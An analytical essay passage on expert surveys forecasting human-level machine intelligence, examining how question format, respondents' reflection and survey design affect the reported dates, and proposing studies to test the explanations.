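Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given the timing of HLMI "a great deal" of thought. This makes improvised answers more plausible, but it doesn't show that the other 92.4% had no views. The AI Impacts FAQ gives the examples that came with the answer options for a similar question, about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. There, "a great deal" meant that the topic had been "a particular interest of mine", while "a lot" already meant having thought enough to have one's own views.

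1,113 people said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about social impacts, compared with 621 who said "a little" or "very little". They may have thought less about dates, but the share of researchers with some view of the timing could still be several times 7.6%.

AI Impacts could use its existing data to check whether some researchers hold stable beliefs about HLMI dates while others don't. About 10% of respondents said they had given the social impacts of AI a great deal of thought, which would be around 85 people for each format of the HLMI question. If their 50% dates vary as much as everyone else's, chance alone would rarely make the typical dates in the two formats differ by more than a factor of 1.3, so a twofold gap would be easy to see. If the gap disappeared among these respondents, some researchers probably do hold stable beliefs, though people with a special interest in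 AI's future may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

Experience seems to make little difference to the dates. In the 2023 survey, neither time in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on HLMI forecasts. If researchers gradually arrived at a considered date over years of work, we might expect experienced researchers to answer differently from newcomers. But both might also consider the question carefully and reach the same date, and the groups compared had only 36 to 65 people each.

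*Forecasting AI Progress* found no significant correlation between people's dates for human-level machine intelligence and their dates for nearer milestones. People with a settled view of how fast AI is moving should tend to give early dates for both or late dates for both, so this result suggests that many people answer each question separately. However, an average of only 36.5 people forecast each milestone. With 36 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be significant, so the survey could easily have missed a modest one.

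In 2016, more than half of respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about when HLMI will exist. In 2023, 44% chose that answer and only 10% chose "a lot".

The number of people who answered "not much" is plausible, even though the 50% dates mostly run from 7 to 50 years away, because a fair number of people in any group are close to the middle. If the dates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 44% of the 2023 respondents would have a 50% date between about 12 and 35 years away. Someone in that group whose own range covers 45 years could reasonably say they disagree "not much" with a typical date of 20 years. However, the people who chose "not much" may not be the ones near the middle.

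The answers suggest that many researchers have not compared dates with their colleagues. Learning that equally qualified people disagree by decades should usually make a person less sure. A range that someone stated before learning this may be narrower than the one they would give on reflection.

It seems most likely that most respondents improvise their answers from real but vague views, while perhaps a minority have more settled views. The evidence is indirect, and much of it would also fit imprecise beliefs. If Ana has only a rough idea of the date, it may be hard to say whether she picks a distribution from a set or makes one up.

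### How Grace and Adamczewski interpret the gap

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, lists serious limitations in the AI Impacts FAQ, the first being that "experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable". She recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates, and thinks they are often a better reason to do urgent, more careful analysis than to act on the exact figures. She still thinks they are worth collecting, because every AI policy depends on some guess about the future, and an explicit guess by informed people is often better than an unstated one by whoever makes the decision.

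Grace also points out that a group can be accurate even when its individual members are not. The 2025 paper makes the same point about averages of noisy predictions, but adds that even the average may be a poor guide if unimportant changes of wording produce large changes in the answers. This second point matters more for the format gap, because averaging hundreds of answers cancels errors that go in different directions but does not remove a bias that the format introduces into every answer. The gap between the groups is what remains after that averaging.

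Using several wordings, as ESPAI does, at least exposes the problem. Averaging the answers can be more accurate than using either format alone if the two err in opposite directions, but if one format is right, the average will include part of the other's error.

Adamczewski combines the answers for practical reasons and calls the question of whether experts have a defined opinion at all "rather philosophical". Combining answers is a reasonable way to produce a forecast, but it doesn't show what anyone believes. Adamczewski suggests the summary that "the median expert thinks" automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103, while acknowledging that no expert directly answered a question about either year. If most answers are improvised, "thinks" overstates what the survey measured, and "the combined answers imply" would be safer wording.

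### Whether the range already covers the gap

The fixed-probabilities medians run from 5 to 50 years. This range includes the other format's median 50% date of 40 years, so the ranges might be wide enough for the format not to matter.

To see how much the format adds, suppose one person has this range and their uncertainty is lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the number of years follows a bell curve. The 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve are 2.56 standard deviations apart. The natural logarithm of 50/5 is 2.30, so the standard deviation is 2.30 / 2.56, or 0.90.

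The formats' 50% dates are 20 and 40 years away, and the logarithm of 40/20 is 0.69. Each date is therefore 0.35 from the midpoint on this scale. If the person treats the choice of format as one more independent source of error, the two standard deviations combine like the sides of a right triangle:

√(0.90² + 0.35²) = 0.96

This is about 7% more than 0.90. The same calculation works for the difference between HLMI and FAOL, whose aggregate 50% dates are 24 and 93 years away:

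| Source of error added | Standard deviation | Increase | 90% date divided by 10% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | | 10 |
| Question format | 0.96 | 7% | 12 |
| HLMI or FAOL | 1.13 | 25% | 18 |
| Both | 1.18 | 31% | 20 |

The increases are small because the errors combine as squares, which gives the larger error more weight. The standard deviation would double only if typical answers under the two formats differed by a factor of about 22, for example 20 years in one group and about 450 in the other. A range can therefore pass this check even when the format has a very large effect on the answers.

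The range of 5 to 50 years also contains 40 largely because it is so wide. Nothing suggests that respondents widened their ranges to allow for how they would have answered a different form. They were presumably thinking about AI, and if their ranges are too narrow for uncertainty about AI alone, adding 7% won't make them wide enough.

The effect also looks larger when measured in years. Doubling every date in the original range gives 10 to 100 years. Someone who gave equal weight to the original and doubled curves would have a 10–90 range of about 6.5 to 77 years. The range would be about 70 years wide instead of 45, mainly because its center has moved later.

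The question format matters most for the middle of the curve. The fixed-probabilities answers imply about an 83% chance of HLMI within 40 years, while the other group's median answer was 50%. Both groups' ranges include 40 years, but that doesn't help someone deciding on a 40-year pension know which probability is right. Even if a wide range turned out to include the actual date, that would not justify quoting a single 50% date such as 2043 or 2047 as the researchers' view.

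### Studies that could tell the explanations apart

In 2022, *Forecasting AI Progress* called for research into why the two formats give different dates and which is more accurate. A direct approach is to randomly divide people into four groups and question them twice, some weeks apart. One group would answer in years both times, another in probabilities both times, and the other two would switch formats in opposite directions. The first two groups would show how much answers vary when the wording stays the same, and the other two would show how much changing the format adds to that variation.

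Such a study could be small. If a person's estimate of the years until AGI typically changes by a factor of 2.7 between the two occasions, 100 people in each group would be enough to measure the average change to within a factor of about 1.2, and so to detect a doubling. The individual changes would also show whether nearly everyone's estimate shifts somewhat or half of the estimates quadruple.

AI Impacts could ask some respondents to think aloud as they answer. It already tests its questions by having people talk through what they think each one means and how they would answer it. Someone who recalls a date and then converts it would sound different from someone who starts from the first number on the form. But talking may make people think harder than they would alone, so the method could make answers seem better considered than they usually are.

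LEAP surveys the same experts repeatedly, so it can test whether their beliefs respond to evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave at most 30%. OpenAI's system solved one in September 2026, which should have surprised the second group more. If their AGI dates depend on a general view of AI progress, those dates should now move earlier by more than the first group's. If the two groups' dates move by similar amounts, or the changes are unrelated to the earlier forecasts, the dates probably don't depend on such a view.

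Survey teams can also show people where their answers conflict and let them revise, as Karger and colleagues did in their 2026 survey on AI's economic effects. Participants forecast quantities such as GDP growth, both overall and assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. They also gave the probability of each scenario, so their overall forecast should roughly equal the probability-weighted average of the other three.

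For example, a participant might give the three scenarios chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, with growth of 2%, 3% and 4%. The overall forecast should then be

0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 3% + 0.2 × 4% = 2.7%

An overall forecast of 5% would be inconsistent with the scenario forecasts, however likely each scenario is, because it is higher than all of them.

The team emailed experts and superforecasters whose answers failed this check or several looser ones, and showed them those answers. It encouraged them to correct mistakes but told them to keep any answer that reflected their real view. People who spent substantial time on the review could receive another $50. Afterwards, the team excluded forecasts that still fell outside the range of the forecaster's own scenarios.

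For GDP growth, this reduced the number of experts and superforecasters by 8%, from 159 to 146, and the number of people from the general public by 35%, from 401 to 261. The public had no chance to revise their answers, but experts may also make fewer mistakes, so the difference doesn't show how much the review helped. The medians barely changed. For instance, economists' forecast of growth in 2030 under rapid progress went from 3.5% to 3.3%.

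A similar check on AGI dates would probably have larger effects, because the format gap is much bigger than these changes. The software could calculate the chances that a person's 50% dates and ranges imply for 10, 20 and 40 years, then ask whether the person agrees. Someone who gave 20 years for a 50% chance would be shown a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, and could change either figure. People who answered in probabilities would be shown the implied dates.

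People may change an answer after such a check just to look consistent, so the team should randomize the order of the formats and ask again some weeks later without showing the earlier answers. If people who started with years and people who started with probabilities ended up with the same curves, and still gave them weeks later, that would be good evidence that the curves express what researchers believe. If each group stayed close to its starting point, the check would have made the answers consistent without revealing any belief behind them.
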